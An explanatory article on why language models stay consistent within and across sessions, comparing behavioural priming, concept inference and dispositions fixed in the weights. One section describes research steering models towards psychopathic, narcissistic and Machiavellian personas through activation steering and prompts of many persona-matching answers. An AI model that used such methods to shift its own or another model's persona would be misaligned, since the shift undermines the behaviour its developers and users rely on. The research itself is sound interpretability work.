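# Behavioural priming or concept inference: why language models behave consistently within and across sessions

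## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent across sessions?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A model that has answered in one way often keeps answering that way for the rest of the conversation, and some of its habits return in new conversations. There are two main accounts of why earlier answers influence later ones. Behavioural priming is the idea that earlier text directly makes similar behaviour more likely. Concept inference is the idea that the model infers what kind of speaker, task or rule underlies the earlier text and continues accordingly. It is also possible that the earlier answers have no effect, because the model would have behaved that way without them.

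Which of these can hold depends on the model's weights and the text in its context when it answers.

### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. What a model does with them depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a vast range of documents continue, and so learns to imitate many kinds of writers and characters. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

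At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question even when nothing else has changed, so claims about consistency are about how often the model behaves a certain way over many runs.

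The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns its input into probabilities. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores every earlier token for relevance and draws mostly on the tokens with the highest scores. This is how a word near the start of a conversation can affect a word near the end.

Researchers can also alter activations directly through activation steering, which adds a chosen direction, itself a list of numbers, to the activations while the model runs. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) find such a direction by averaging a model's activations on one set of prompts and subtracting the average for a contrasting set. On small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a trait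 such as narcissism raised the probability of answers that fit the trait, without changing the weights or the prompt.

### What the model can see

The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response so far. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, in contrast to the much larger body of text used in training, and gives a capacity of up to a million tokens for current Claude models. Text in the window can change what a model does without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A Stanford AI Lab blog post walks through the standard demonstration, in which the prompt contains a few sentences of financial news, each with a label such as "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabelled sentence, for which the model supplies a fitting label.

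A conversation works the same way. With each new message, the model rereads its own earlier answers as text, along with everything the user wrote, because it keeps no private record of them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request, and OpenAI tells them to add the last output to the next input. A newer option, which Anthropic has in beta, stores the history on the company's servers so that the developer sends only the new message, but the model still works from the text of the whole conversation.

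The "earlier answers" therefore need not be the model's own. Anthropic lets developers insert assistant turns that Claude never wrote. A researcher can use this to add invented answers to a conversation and observe how the model responds.

A model can also lose access to earlier parts of a conversation within one session. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. By default, Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the context window for its newer models and removes it for older ones, so an older model sees its earlier conclusions without the reasoning behind them. In very long conversations, the server can replace early turns with a summary, which may keep the gist but lose the wording.

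A session is one stretch of interaction whose text the model can see. A new session starts without that text unless the user pastes it in or a memory feature copies it in automatically. Claude's memory saves topics as the user chats and carries them into later conversations, and it is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps among the sources that a new chat can use. If an assistant seems as cautious today as it did yesterday, the reason may be that text from yesterday's session was carried over.

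Starting a session without carried-over context takes some care. ChatGPT offers a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" setting, which leaves out memories and custom instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude users can switch off memory for one conversation before sending the first message. Even then, two sessions may share a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. It is text in the context window like any other, and it is often identical in every session.

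### Three things called consistency

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer when asked the same question again, in the same session or a new one. Models can fail at this within a single response. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, agreed in its reasoning, began its reply by denying it, and then retracted the denial in the next sentence. They guess that the model combines the expectation that the Assistant answers "No" to yes-or-no questions about easy sums with the incompatible expectation that it is knowledgeable.

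A model is consistent in a stronger sense if it shows the same trait in different tasks. An adviser who is cautious about money, health and what to assert as fact has such a trait, even though the topics differ. Consistency can also mean that a model's later behaviour matches its self-reports, which are its answers to questions about its own traits, attitudes or intentions.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, show that a model's stated intentions can predict its behaviour much better than its scores on broad personality traits. They gave eleven models two kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five inventory measures broad traits, with items about being a cautious person, for example. The other kind is based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory of how attitudes and intentions lead to action, and has items about one action in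 one setting, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific acts above about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation, while stated intentions reach about 0.47. When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, the models' answers about a specific behaviour correlated with that behaviour at 0.40 on average across tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while the best correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.07. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was negative, as the researchers had expected from work on people.

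A model's behaviour can thus roughly match the intentions it has just reported without showing any sign of a general trait. But the questionnaire was still in the context window when the task began, so the 0.40 figure is equally compatible with a stable intention and with the model matching its output to the earlier text.

### Three cautious answers about money

Suppose a user asks a language model whether to put all her savings into one company's shares, then whether to borrow money to invest, then whether to lend a large sum to a friend's new business. Each time, the model recommends the safer course. She then asks whether to choose an operation or a drug, when the operation offers a better chance of a cure but a higher risk of serious harm. The model recommends the drug.

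On the behavioural-priming account, three answers about money that are full of warnings and safe recommendations make a similar medical answer more likely, without the model estimating who or what produced them. The money answers are the prime (the text whose influence is in question), and the medical answer is the target.

The idea of priming comes from psychology, where it means that exposure to one stimulus affects the response to a later one. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes how people are more likely to produce a sentence structure they have just encountered. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) gives two mechanisms that psychologists have proposed for this: activation that lingers briefly after a sentence, and slower learning that changes how often a person uses a structure. In a language model, text in the context window is the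 closest equivalent to lingering activation, and a change in the weights is the closest equivalent to slower learning. Behavioural priming concerns only the context window.

Priming does not require repeated words. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) lists effects in people at the level of words, meanings and sentence structure, and notes that priming at one level can strengthen it at another. A general leaning towards the safe option might in principle carry over from decisions about shares to decisions about surgery, even with hardly a word in common. Priming therefore can't be distinguished from inference by how abstract the carry-over is.

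On the concept-inference account, the model uses the three replies as evidence to estimate a latent concept, the hidden cause of the text, and predicts the next reply from that estimate. The concept might be a persona (a pattern of traits and knowledge that a model expresses as if it were one speaker), a task, or a rule such as "always recommend the safer option". The Stanford AI Lab post describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in pre-training. Real documents are coherent. A news report remains a news report throughout, so predicting its next sentence well takes some estimate of what kind of document it is. The same ability would let a model estimate what kind of adviser is speaking in a conversation.

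Bigelow and colleagues express such estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. This is convenient because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose that, in the example of the user and her savings, the model starts with a 10 per cent probability that the adviser in this conversation is a cautious type. The odds are then 1 to 9, and the natural log-odds are about −2.2. If a cautious adviser is three times as likely as any other to give each of the money replies, each reply adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.1. After three replies the log-odds are about +1.1, which means odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent, and the model now answers the medical question mostly as a cautious adviser would. Bigelow and colleagues call this probability the model's "belief" in the concept, a technical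 term that doesn't imply conscious opinion.

Both accounts predict that the model will recommend the drug. Their predictions differ if the user starts the conversation by asking for the most conservative option on every money question. Her request then explains the cautious replies, so they reveal little about the adviser, and a model that infers what the adviser is like should carry little caution over to surgery. If only priming is at work, the caution should carry over about as much as before, because the cautious text is still in the context window.

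Results called "priming" can also fit the concept-inference account. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) gives a model either a passage on a vivid theme, such as an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical specification, and then sets the same creative task, such as inventing a name or a tagline. It counts the difference between the two sets of responses as priming. The matched control is good evidence that the earlier passage affected the responses, but a model that inferred what sort of writing the situation calls for would produce the same difference. Kocielnik and colleagues also use the phrase "behavioral priming", for cases where an evaluative prompt acts as a weak instruction to behave in the way it describes. Either priming or concept inference could produce that kind of effect.

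### What the weights bring to every conversation

A fixed disposition is a tendency encoded in the weights before any conversation begins. Marks and colleagues trace much of an assistant's behaviour to such a disposition. In their account, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then shape the model's replies. A disposition can also be much narrower than a persona, like the apparent bias towards "No" on easy sums.

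In the example, developers may have trained the assistant to be careful with both savings and health. It would then recommend the drug to anyone, and the three money replies would not affect that recommendation. They would resemble the medical reply because all four come from the same weights. Kocielnik and colleagues call this pattern "common-cause coupling" and contrast it with "within-session context priming", where the match depends on the earlier answers still being in the context window. An experimenter can tell the two apart by comparing the assistant's reply to the medical question alone with its reply after three reckless money answers that the experimenter has inserted.

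Fixed disposition and concept inference can work together. Training sets the starting value of −2.2 in the log-odds sum, so a model whose training favoured caution would start higher and need fewer cautious replies to bring the sum above zero. Priming can also act on top of a disposition.

Consistency across sessions has fewer possible explanations than consistency within one, because priming and inference both need visible text. If a new session shares only the question with the old one, the old answers cannot influence it, and a habit that returns must come from the weights. If the sessions also share a system prompt, the habit may come from the prompt instead, since it can prime the model or serve as evidence for a persona each time. Kocielnik and colleagues ran the behavioural task in a new thread without the questionnaire answers, but kept the same system prompt, temperature and random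 seed. Agreement between self-report and behaviour persisted on some tasks and vanished on others. Where it persisted, either the weights or the shared prompt could have sustained it.

If replacing the three cautious money answers with reckless ones changes the medical advice, a fixed disposition in the weights cannot by itself explain that advice, because the weights are the same in both runs.

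## How could earlier text prime later behaviour?

Psychologists have repeatedly replicated a priming effect on sentence structure, but other laboratories failed to replicate some famous priming effects on social behaviour.

### Priming in people

English speakers can say "The pilot sent the nurse a letter", which is called the double-object form, or "The pilot sent a letter to the nurse", which is called the prepositional form. In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock reported that people who had just repeated a sentence in one form tended to use that form again when they described an unrelated picture, an effect known as structural priming. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* surveys the research on humans and reports that the effect grows with repeated exposure, tends to weaken when other material intervenes, and is stronger when the two sentences share words.

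Social psychologists made the bolder claim that words could change what people do as well as how they speak. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students who unscrambled sentences containing words linked to old age, such as "wrinkle", then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, timing the walkers with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, participants walked more slowly only when Doyen's team had led the people running the sessions to expect it. In 2018 dozens of laboratories jointly repeated another well-known study, in which thinking about professors had seemed to improve scores on general-knowledge questions, and found practically no effect.

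We can conclude little about language models from these failures, because a model receives the prime differently. A person no longer has the prime in front of them when the target appears, so any influence has to survive in memory. A model still has the prime in its context window, word for word, so the influence need not fade. Researchers can also run the same model twice from the same starting point with different primes, and read off the probability of every possible answer instead of observing only one choice.

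The experimental design, in which only the prime changes, does carry over. The lesson of the corridor study does too, because a prompt that reveals what the experimenter expects can produce the expected behaviour without any priming.

### Measuring priming in a model

The 2021 study *Structural Persistence in Language Models* introduced a measure that later work has built on:

priming effect = log P(target | prime of the same structure) − log P(target | prime of a different structure)

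Both terms use the same target sentence because some sentences are more probable than others whatever comes before them. The two primes have the same content. For example, the researchers compared the probability of "The professor sent the tea to the band" after "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and after "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". With natural logarithms, a priming effect of 0.7 means that the target is about twice as probable after the matching prime as after the mismatched one.

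The same subtraction works for actions. For the cautious adviser, it would be the log-probability of recommending the drug after the three money answers minus the log-probability of recommending it after three reckless ones.

Shared vocabulary is the obvious alternative explanation for structural priming, so the researchers built a corpus that excluded it. Prime and target shared no nouns or verbs, used different articles, and contained no pairs of words that people associate with each other. In the prepositional form, one sentence used "to" and the other "for". The researchers paired each target with ten different primes.

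The models were from the GPT-2 generation and are now of historical interest. Most showed some priming for most structures, but only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed it for all four structures tested: the two forms above, active sentences and passive sentences. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after a matching prime than after a mismatched one in 81 per cent of passive cases and 60.5 per cent of active ones, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

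Priming in GPT-2 Large depended on meaning and shared words as well as sentence structure. Even with vocabulary controlled, the effect turned negative for active and prepositional targets when the prime was grammatical nonsense, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", whereas people show priming from nonsense too. The model's priming effect was much larger when the prime and target shared words.

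Two years later, in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) repeated the test and concluded that language models do not tend to show structural priming. They objected that a single model is like a single experimental subject, so they made a population of about 50 variants from each model by switching off a different random tenth of its artificial neurons in each variant.

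When a measure subtracts one prime's effect from another's, finding no structural priming means that a prime with a different structure helped the target about as much as a matching one, so the prime may still have had an effect. The conflict with the earlier study is also smaller than it looks. Roberts and colleagues used GPT-2 models only up to the medium size, and the two versions that had shown priming for every structure were larger. Several of their other models, such as BERT, fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and the 2021 study had found no consistent priming in models of that type. Switching off neurons may also weaken a real but delicate effect.

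### Why rare primes have larger effects

In people, an unexpected sentence structure has a stronger priming effect than an expected one, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" occurs more often in the double-object form ("The doctor gave the judge a book") than in the prepositional form ("The doctor gave a book to the judge"). The prepositional sentence is therefore less expected, and it more strongly increases the chance that a person will use the same form next time.

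The two explanations of human priming, lingering activation and slower learning, differ on whether surprising sentences should prime people more strongly. Lingering activation would not depend on how surprising a sentence was. If people instead learn by predicting what they will hear and adjusting in proportion to their error, a surprising sentence produces a larger adjustment. Psychologists therefore took the stronger priming from surprising sentences as evidence for error-driven learning.

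In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) applied the same reasoning to language models. They estimated how strongly a model preferred one form over the other for each of 22 verbs. They then placed a prime sentence with that verb before a target sentence with a different verb, and checked whether less expected primes had a larger effect on the target.

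As a check, they first updated the weights of the smallest GPT-2 on one prime at a time. This kind of training is error-driven by construction, and it produced the inverse frequency effect. With the prime in the context window and the weights fixed, none of the three GPT-2 models showed the effect. Three of Meta's Llama 2 models showed it unevenly, and GPT-3 showed it clearly when the recipient was a pronoun, as in "gave him a book". The effect in GPT-3 was modest. Going from a verb that never takes the prepositional form to one that always does would lower the prepositional share of the targets by about 8 percentage points.

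Zhou and colleagues conclude that the larger models compute something like an error signal while processing text. This conclusion depends on an assumption from psychology that only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect. But a model that treated the prime as evidence about a hidden cause could also shift further after a sentence it had assigned a low probability. The effect is still evidence against the simplest kind of priming, in which every earlier sentence has the same influence however surprising it was.

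### Priming when the model writes for itself

All these studies measured the probability of sentences that the researchers had written. A model might assign slightly higher probabilities to matching sentences without writing more of them. The September 2026 study *Patterns of Priming in Production* tested this with seven base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training. Each model received a prime followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "The student sent the", and completed it. A program trained for the task then classified each completed sentence as prepositional, double-object or neither.

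Averaged over the seven models, the rates were as follows.

| Text before the unfinished sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence in neither form | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A sentence in the other of the two forms | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A sentence in the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A sentence in the same form, with one of its nouns repeated in the unfinished sentence | 33.3% | 21.2% |

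A matching prime raised the rate in every model, but so did a prime in the other form. For prepositional completions, a double-object prime produced more than half the rise over the no-prime rate that a prepositional prime did. Both forms describe someone passing something to someone else, so a sentence about giving seems to make another one more likely, whatever its form. Matching the structure adds about 7 percentage points. This fits the 2023 result better than it first appears to, since a prime can have a large effect even when only part of it depends on structure.

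The table also shows a version of the inverse frequency effect. The matching prime roughly doubled the rate of the rarer double-object form compared with the mismatched prime, but raised the prepositional rate by only about a third. The prepositional form still gained more percentage points because the models wrote it more often.

Repeating a noun helped the double-object form most. The repetition was meant to make the two sentences read as one story, so the gain could come from the story or from the repeated word. In almost every comparison, completions that matched the prime's structure also reused more of its words. But most of those completions were longer than the prime, so the models were not just filling the same sequence of word types with new words.

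The automatic classification added some noise to these figures. For one model, EuroLLM-1.7B, human readers agreed with only about half of the program's prepositional labels. The researchers also labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand, and the effects were mostly in the same direction, but the evidence was weak. With unrelated primes, the only reliable increase was in Phi-2's prepositional completions, which rose from 6 per cent with no prime to 22 per cent. Each hand-labelled group had only 100 sentences, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

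Themes can also prime later behaviour. *ImplicitMemBench* gave 17 models a vivid passage, followed by two turns of neutral technical text, and then asked them to come up with new names and taglines. Their answers still showed moderate influence from the passage. Another language model judged how far the theme had carried over.

### How a model can copy without inferring

The link between matching structures and repeated words suggests one way priming could work inside a model. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what followed it.

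Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and, some paragraphs later, reaches "Dr" again. To keep things simple, treat each word as one token.

1. In an early layer of the network, one attention head moves information from each token to the token after it. The position of "Okafor" now contains the information that "Dr" came just before.
2. At the second "Dr", an induction head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for one that came just after a "Dr". It finds "Okafor".
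3. The head moves the identity of that token to the current position, which raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

These steps don't require the model to estimate who Dr Okafor is or what kind of document mentions her. They also work on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They are probably the clearest known example of earlier text directly raising the probability of similar text.

Literal copying cannot explain priming between sentences with no words in common. Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, including some that pick out the corresponding word in a translation. Such a head could in principle respond to a sentence pattern, but the priming studies did not look for one.

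Copying a phrase can also change the substance of an answer. Suppose each of the adviser's money answers contains the phrase "I would recommend the safer option". When the medical answer reaches "I would recommend", an induction head makes "the safer option" more likely. Once the model has written those words, the natural way to finish the sentence is to name the drug. To an observer, caution would seem to have spread from the money answers to the medical one, even though only the phrase had carried over.

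### Repeated words before and after post-training

In *Automatic or Controlled?* (August 2026), Ren and Wang tested how much a repeated word affects a model's answer and found that post-training changes the pattern. They compared seven base models with eight instruction-tuned models, which have also had post-training. All were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

In the main experiment, a model classified nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target words appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between, and the earlier words and answers stayed in the context window. At each appearance, Ren and Wang calculated the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. They defined priming as the rise in this margin since the first appearance.

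By a word's fourth appearance, the margin rose by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model, and the number of words between appearances made no detectable difference. In the instruction-tuned models, the change ranged from +3.8 to −4.1 and usually shrank as the number of words between appearances increased. Two of these models, Mistral and the largest Qwen 2.5, became worse at classifying a word they had already classified. In the Qwen 2.5 family, priming was about the same across four sizes of base model, but in the instruction-tuned versions it fell from +3.8 in the smallest to −4.1 in the largest.

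A second experiment used sentences with many plausible endings, such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___", where the target was "rash". Each target word completed four different sentences. By the fourth, its log-probability had risen by 2.1 to 4.1 in the base models, which makes the word roughly 8 to 60 times as probable. The rise in the instruction-tuned models was 0.6 to 1.9, and it again faded with distance but did not reverse in any of them. People who did matched versions of both tasks also improved with repetition, and their improvement faded with distance but did not reverse.

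In the classification task, the answer "living" appears next to the earlier "tiger", so the model could look up its old answer. To test this, Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots and left the words in place. Priming in the base models dropped to an average of 0.7, about 15 per cent of its former size. Most of the effect therefore depended on the visible answers, though seeing the word again still helped a little.

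In seven of the eight instruction-tuned models, removing the answers made priming negative, with averages from −1.3 to −4.8. The largest Qwen 2.5 still benefited when one word intervened, but not when seven or more did. Ren and Wang suggest that these models treat the missing answers as evidence against their earlier judgement. This explanation is speculative, and they also mention that these models may handle repeated words differently because post-training gave them a general tendency to avoid repetition. Either way, repeating a word does not always make these models more likely to give the same answer.

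In another test, Ren and Wang used the letters A and B as labels and swapped their meanings partway through. A model that copied its old answers should do worse on words it had seen than on new ones. Three of the seven base models did significantly better on the old words, and the other four did better but not significantly. In the base version of Llama 3, the margin was 5.0 for old words and 4.0 for new ones. Copying the label can't explain this advantage, so seeing a word before must have made it easier to classify. No instruction-tuned model showed a significant benefit.

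Ren and Wang also disabled the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted priming. This cut the priming effect from 6.9 to 2.6 in base Llama 3 but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version. They chose these heads by where the heads attended and did not check whether they followed the induction steps. A head that matched only the token immediately before would not be enough to find the old answer for "tiger", since every item ends with the same "Answer:". That takes a match over a longer stretch of text.

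Most of the evidence for strong, direct priming comes from base models, but the assistants that people talk to have all had post-training, so they are more like the instruction-tuned models. It would be a mistake to apply the base-model numbers to an assistant's advice, and extending them from single words to a trait such as caution would be a guess.

### A toy model of fading influence

A small calculation makes the priming account definite enough to test. Suppose each earlier act adds something to the log-odds of a similar act now, and that the addition is larger when the two acts are more alike and smaller when they are further apart:

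log-odds of a cautious act = b + the sum, over earlier cautious acts, of w × s × r^k

Here *b* is the log-odds with no earlier acts, and *w* is the push from an identical act immediately before. The similarity *s* runs from 0 to 1. The number *r* is the share of the push that remains after each intervening reply, and *k* is the number of those replies. A reckless act enters the sum with a minus sign.

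We can return to the adviser example with invented values. Without any earlier conversation, the model recommends the drug 30 per cent of the time, so *b* is about −0.85. We set *w* to 1 and the similarity between a money answer and a medical answer to 0.5, and we assume that 80 per cent of the push remains after each reply.

- The latest money answer has no replies in between and adds 0.5.
- The middle one adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
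- The earliest adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Together the cautious answers add 1.22, which brings the log-odds to about 0.37, so the model recommends the drug 59 per cent of the time. Three reckless answers would subtract 1.22 and bring the rate down to 11 per cent. The priming measure is the natural logarithm of 59/11, about 1.7. If ten exchanges on neutral topics separated the cautious answers from the medical question, the 1.22 would shrink to 0.13 and the rate would fall back to 33 per cent.

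The experiments suggest how these settings vary between models. For repeated words in base models, distance made no detectable difference, so *r* was close to 1. It was lower in most instruction-tuned models. In the 2021 study, moving the prime further back among filler sentences also reduced its effect on GPT-2 Large, most sharply for the double-object and prepositional forms. Priming increased with each additional matching sentence, up to five, as the sum predicts. But the study compared all of them with a single mismatched sentence, so some of the increase may have come from having more text.

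The sum is too simple in at least two ways. To match the inverse frequency effect, *w* must be larger for surprising acts. The pushes also cannot keep adding up indefinitely. In the base version of Llama 3, the margin for a repeated word had risen in total by 3.9 at its second appearance, 6.8 at its third, and only 6.9 at its fourth.

The similarity of 0.5 is harder to explain. A warning about shares and a recommendation of a drug are alike mainly because both are cautious, not because they share words or structure. A model that gives them a high similarity must already represent caution in some form, which is part of what it would need to infer a cautious adviser. The sum still has no term for why the earlier answers were cautious, so those answers add the same 1.22 even when the user asked for caution.

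## How could a model infer a hidden concept from a conversation?

In the priming account, each cautious answer directly makes the next one more likely to be cautious, whereas in the concept-inference account, earlier answers affect the next one only by changing the model's estimate of who or what produced them.

### Averaging over possible speakers

Researchers write this account as a mixture formula:

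p(y | x) = the sum, over all concepts c, of p(y | c) × p(c | x)

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is a possible next answer, and *c* is a latent concept, such as a type of adviser. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y | c) is the probability that an adviser of type *c* would give that answer, and p(c | x) is the probability that the adviser is of type *c*, given the conversation. The prediction is an average of what the different types would say, weighted by how probable each type is.

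By Bayes' rule, each concept's weight, p(c | x), is proportional to p(c) × p(x | c). The prior, p(c), is the probability of the concept before the conversation begins, and in a language model it comes from training. The likelihood, p(x | c), is how probable the conversation would be if that concept had produced it.

Suppose a model starts with a 2 per cent probability that the adviser in a conversation avoids almost every risk. Such an adviser chooses the safe option 80 per cent of the time, and any other adviser 20 per cent of the time. Each safe answer is four times as likely from a risk-avoiding adviser as from any other, so it multiplies the odds of that concept by four. The odds start at 1 to 49, and three safe answers raise them to 64 to 49, a probability of about 57 per cent.

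| Safe answers so far | Probability of the very cautious adviser | Probability that the next answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 21% |
| 1 | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% |
| 4 | 84% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 6 | 99% | 79% |

The belief passes one half at the third answer. The last column levels off at 80 per cent because, even when the belief reaches 100 per cent, the model predicts only what the adviser would do. The priming sum needs an extra assumption to level off.

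If the user has asked for the most conservative option every time, a safe answer is about as likely with the concept as without it, so the odds stay near 1 to 49.

### How the formula came to explain learning from examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the mixture formula to explain why GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in its prompt, even though it had been trained only to predict text. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish".

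Their explanation uses a simplified picture of the training text, in which each document begins with a random choice of concept. The concept sets the rules of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a word at each step. In a short biography, for example, the text might move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such a document well, a language model has to estimate its concept.

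Xie and colleagues then analysed how wrong concepts lose weight as a prompt gets longer. If each example is on average half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. With enough examples, the weight of every wrong concept in the average becomes negligible, so the right concept determines the prediction.

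However, a list of examples jumps between subjects in ways that natural documents don't. A biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump adds noise to the inference. The proof shows that the model still infers the right concept if each example provides enough information about it to outweigh this noise.

The proof describes an ideal predictor that reproduces the statistics of its training text exactly. To test whether real networks behave similarly, Xie and colleagues trained small ones on artificial text with this structure. Both transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind, learned from examples in the prompt. This ability depended on the training text having latent concepts. The networks' accuracy also varied with the order of the examples, which later became the basis of an objection.

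The Stanford AI Lab post describes tests of 12 larger models on 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the prompts with random ones barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points when researchers swapped the example sentences for unrelated text, or the labels for arbitrary English words. A program that had to learn the task from the examples alone would fail with random labels, whereas a model that only has to recognise a familiar task can still use the kind of sentence and the set of possible labels as clues. Priming could also explain part of this result, since seeing a set of labels might make the model more likely to produce them.

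The same post mentions a case that fits less well, in which GPT-3 learned an invented rule that matched sports with animals and vegetables with sports. That rule is very unlikely to have appeared in its training data, so GPT-3 must at least have combined simpler concepts to produce it.

### A formula for belief

Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical model that can be fitted to data. They consider only two possibilities, a target persona and everything else. They assume that the probability of an answer that matches the persona equals the language model's belief in the persona. This is simpler than the adviser example, where even a very cautious adviser sometimes takes a risk.

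In the adviser example, the log-odds start at −3.9 and rise by 1.4 with each safe answer. Bigelow and colleagues change this simple sum in two ways. Earlier work on long prompts had found that additional examples help less and less, so they discount the evidence. Instead of growing in proportion to *N*, the number of examples, it grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. They also add a term for activation steering. If a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, adding more of that direction should raise the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The result is:

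log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

The steering strength is *m*, and *a* is how strongly the model responds to it. The starting log-odds are *b*, and γ sets the weight of the evidence. One of the paper's intermediate formulas has a minus sign that conflicts with an earlier definition, but the log-odds form avoids the problem.

The formula gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than not. At that point the log-odds are zero, so the evidence exactly cancels the rest of the sum:

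γ × N^(1−α) = −(a × m + b)

Dividing by γ and undoing the power gives the crossover point:

N* = (−(a × m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

If *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of *N*. Without steering, the probability of the persona reaches 50 per cent when the square root is 6, which takes 36 examples. The probability is only 5 per cent after 9 examples and 27 per cent after 25, but it reaches 73 per cent after 49. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the square root has to reach only 4 for a probability of 50 per cent, so 16 examples are enough. Steering that subtracts 2 raises the number needed to 64.

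Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. Their formula adds the effects of the two to get the log-odds, so it predicts that a given amount of steering shifts the log-odds equally at every prompt length. Fitting the formula cannot confirm their description, since adding 2 to the log-odds has the same effect whether the 2 is called a change in the prior or evidence.

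### How well the formula fits

The experiments used yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The target personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all answered as the persona would. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model could not imitate the persona by repeating the more common answer.

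The main tests used three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each combination of prompt length and steering strength, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, γ and α to the 725 averages for each model and persona.

The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with Llama's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula also did well on Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

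These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because each test left out only two or three neighbouring steering strengths, many of them 0.1 apart, and kept every prompt length in the fit. The formula mostly had to interpolate across small gaps where behaviour changes smoothly. Predicting behaviour after 128 examples from behaviour after 20 would have been a harder test.

The formula also has a limited range. With very strong steering, the models' answers drifted back towards chance, even in long prompts. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini.

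The formula describes averages, so an observer can infer little from it about any single conversation. If each conversation switched abruptly to the persona, but at a different point, the average over 100 of them would still be a smooth curve, and the observer might wrongly conclude that belief rises gradually in each one.

The discount is another weak point. Bayes' rule does not require it, and Bigelow and colleagues added it to fit the data. Fifty statements about narcissism overlap heavily, so the fiftieth adds little new evidence. That overlap could justify a discount, but it should then determine α, which in practice is chosen to give the best fit. The formula also has only two concepts, so it cannot describe a model choosing among several personas.

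### The same curve without inference

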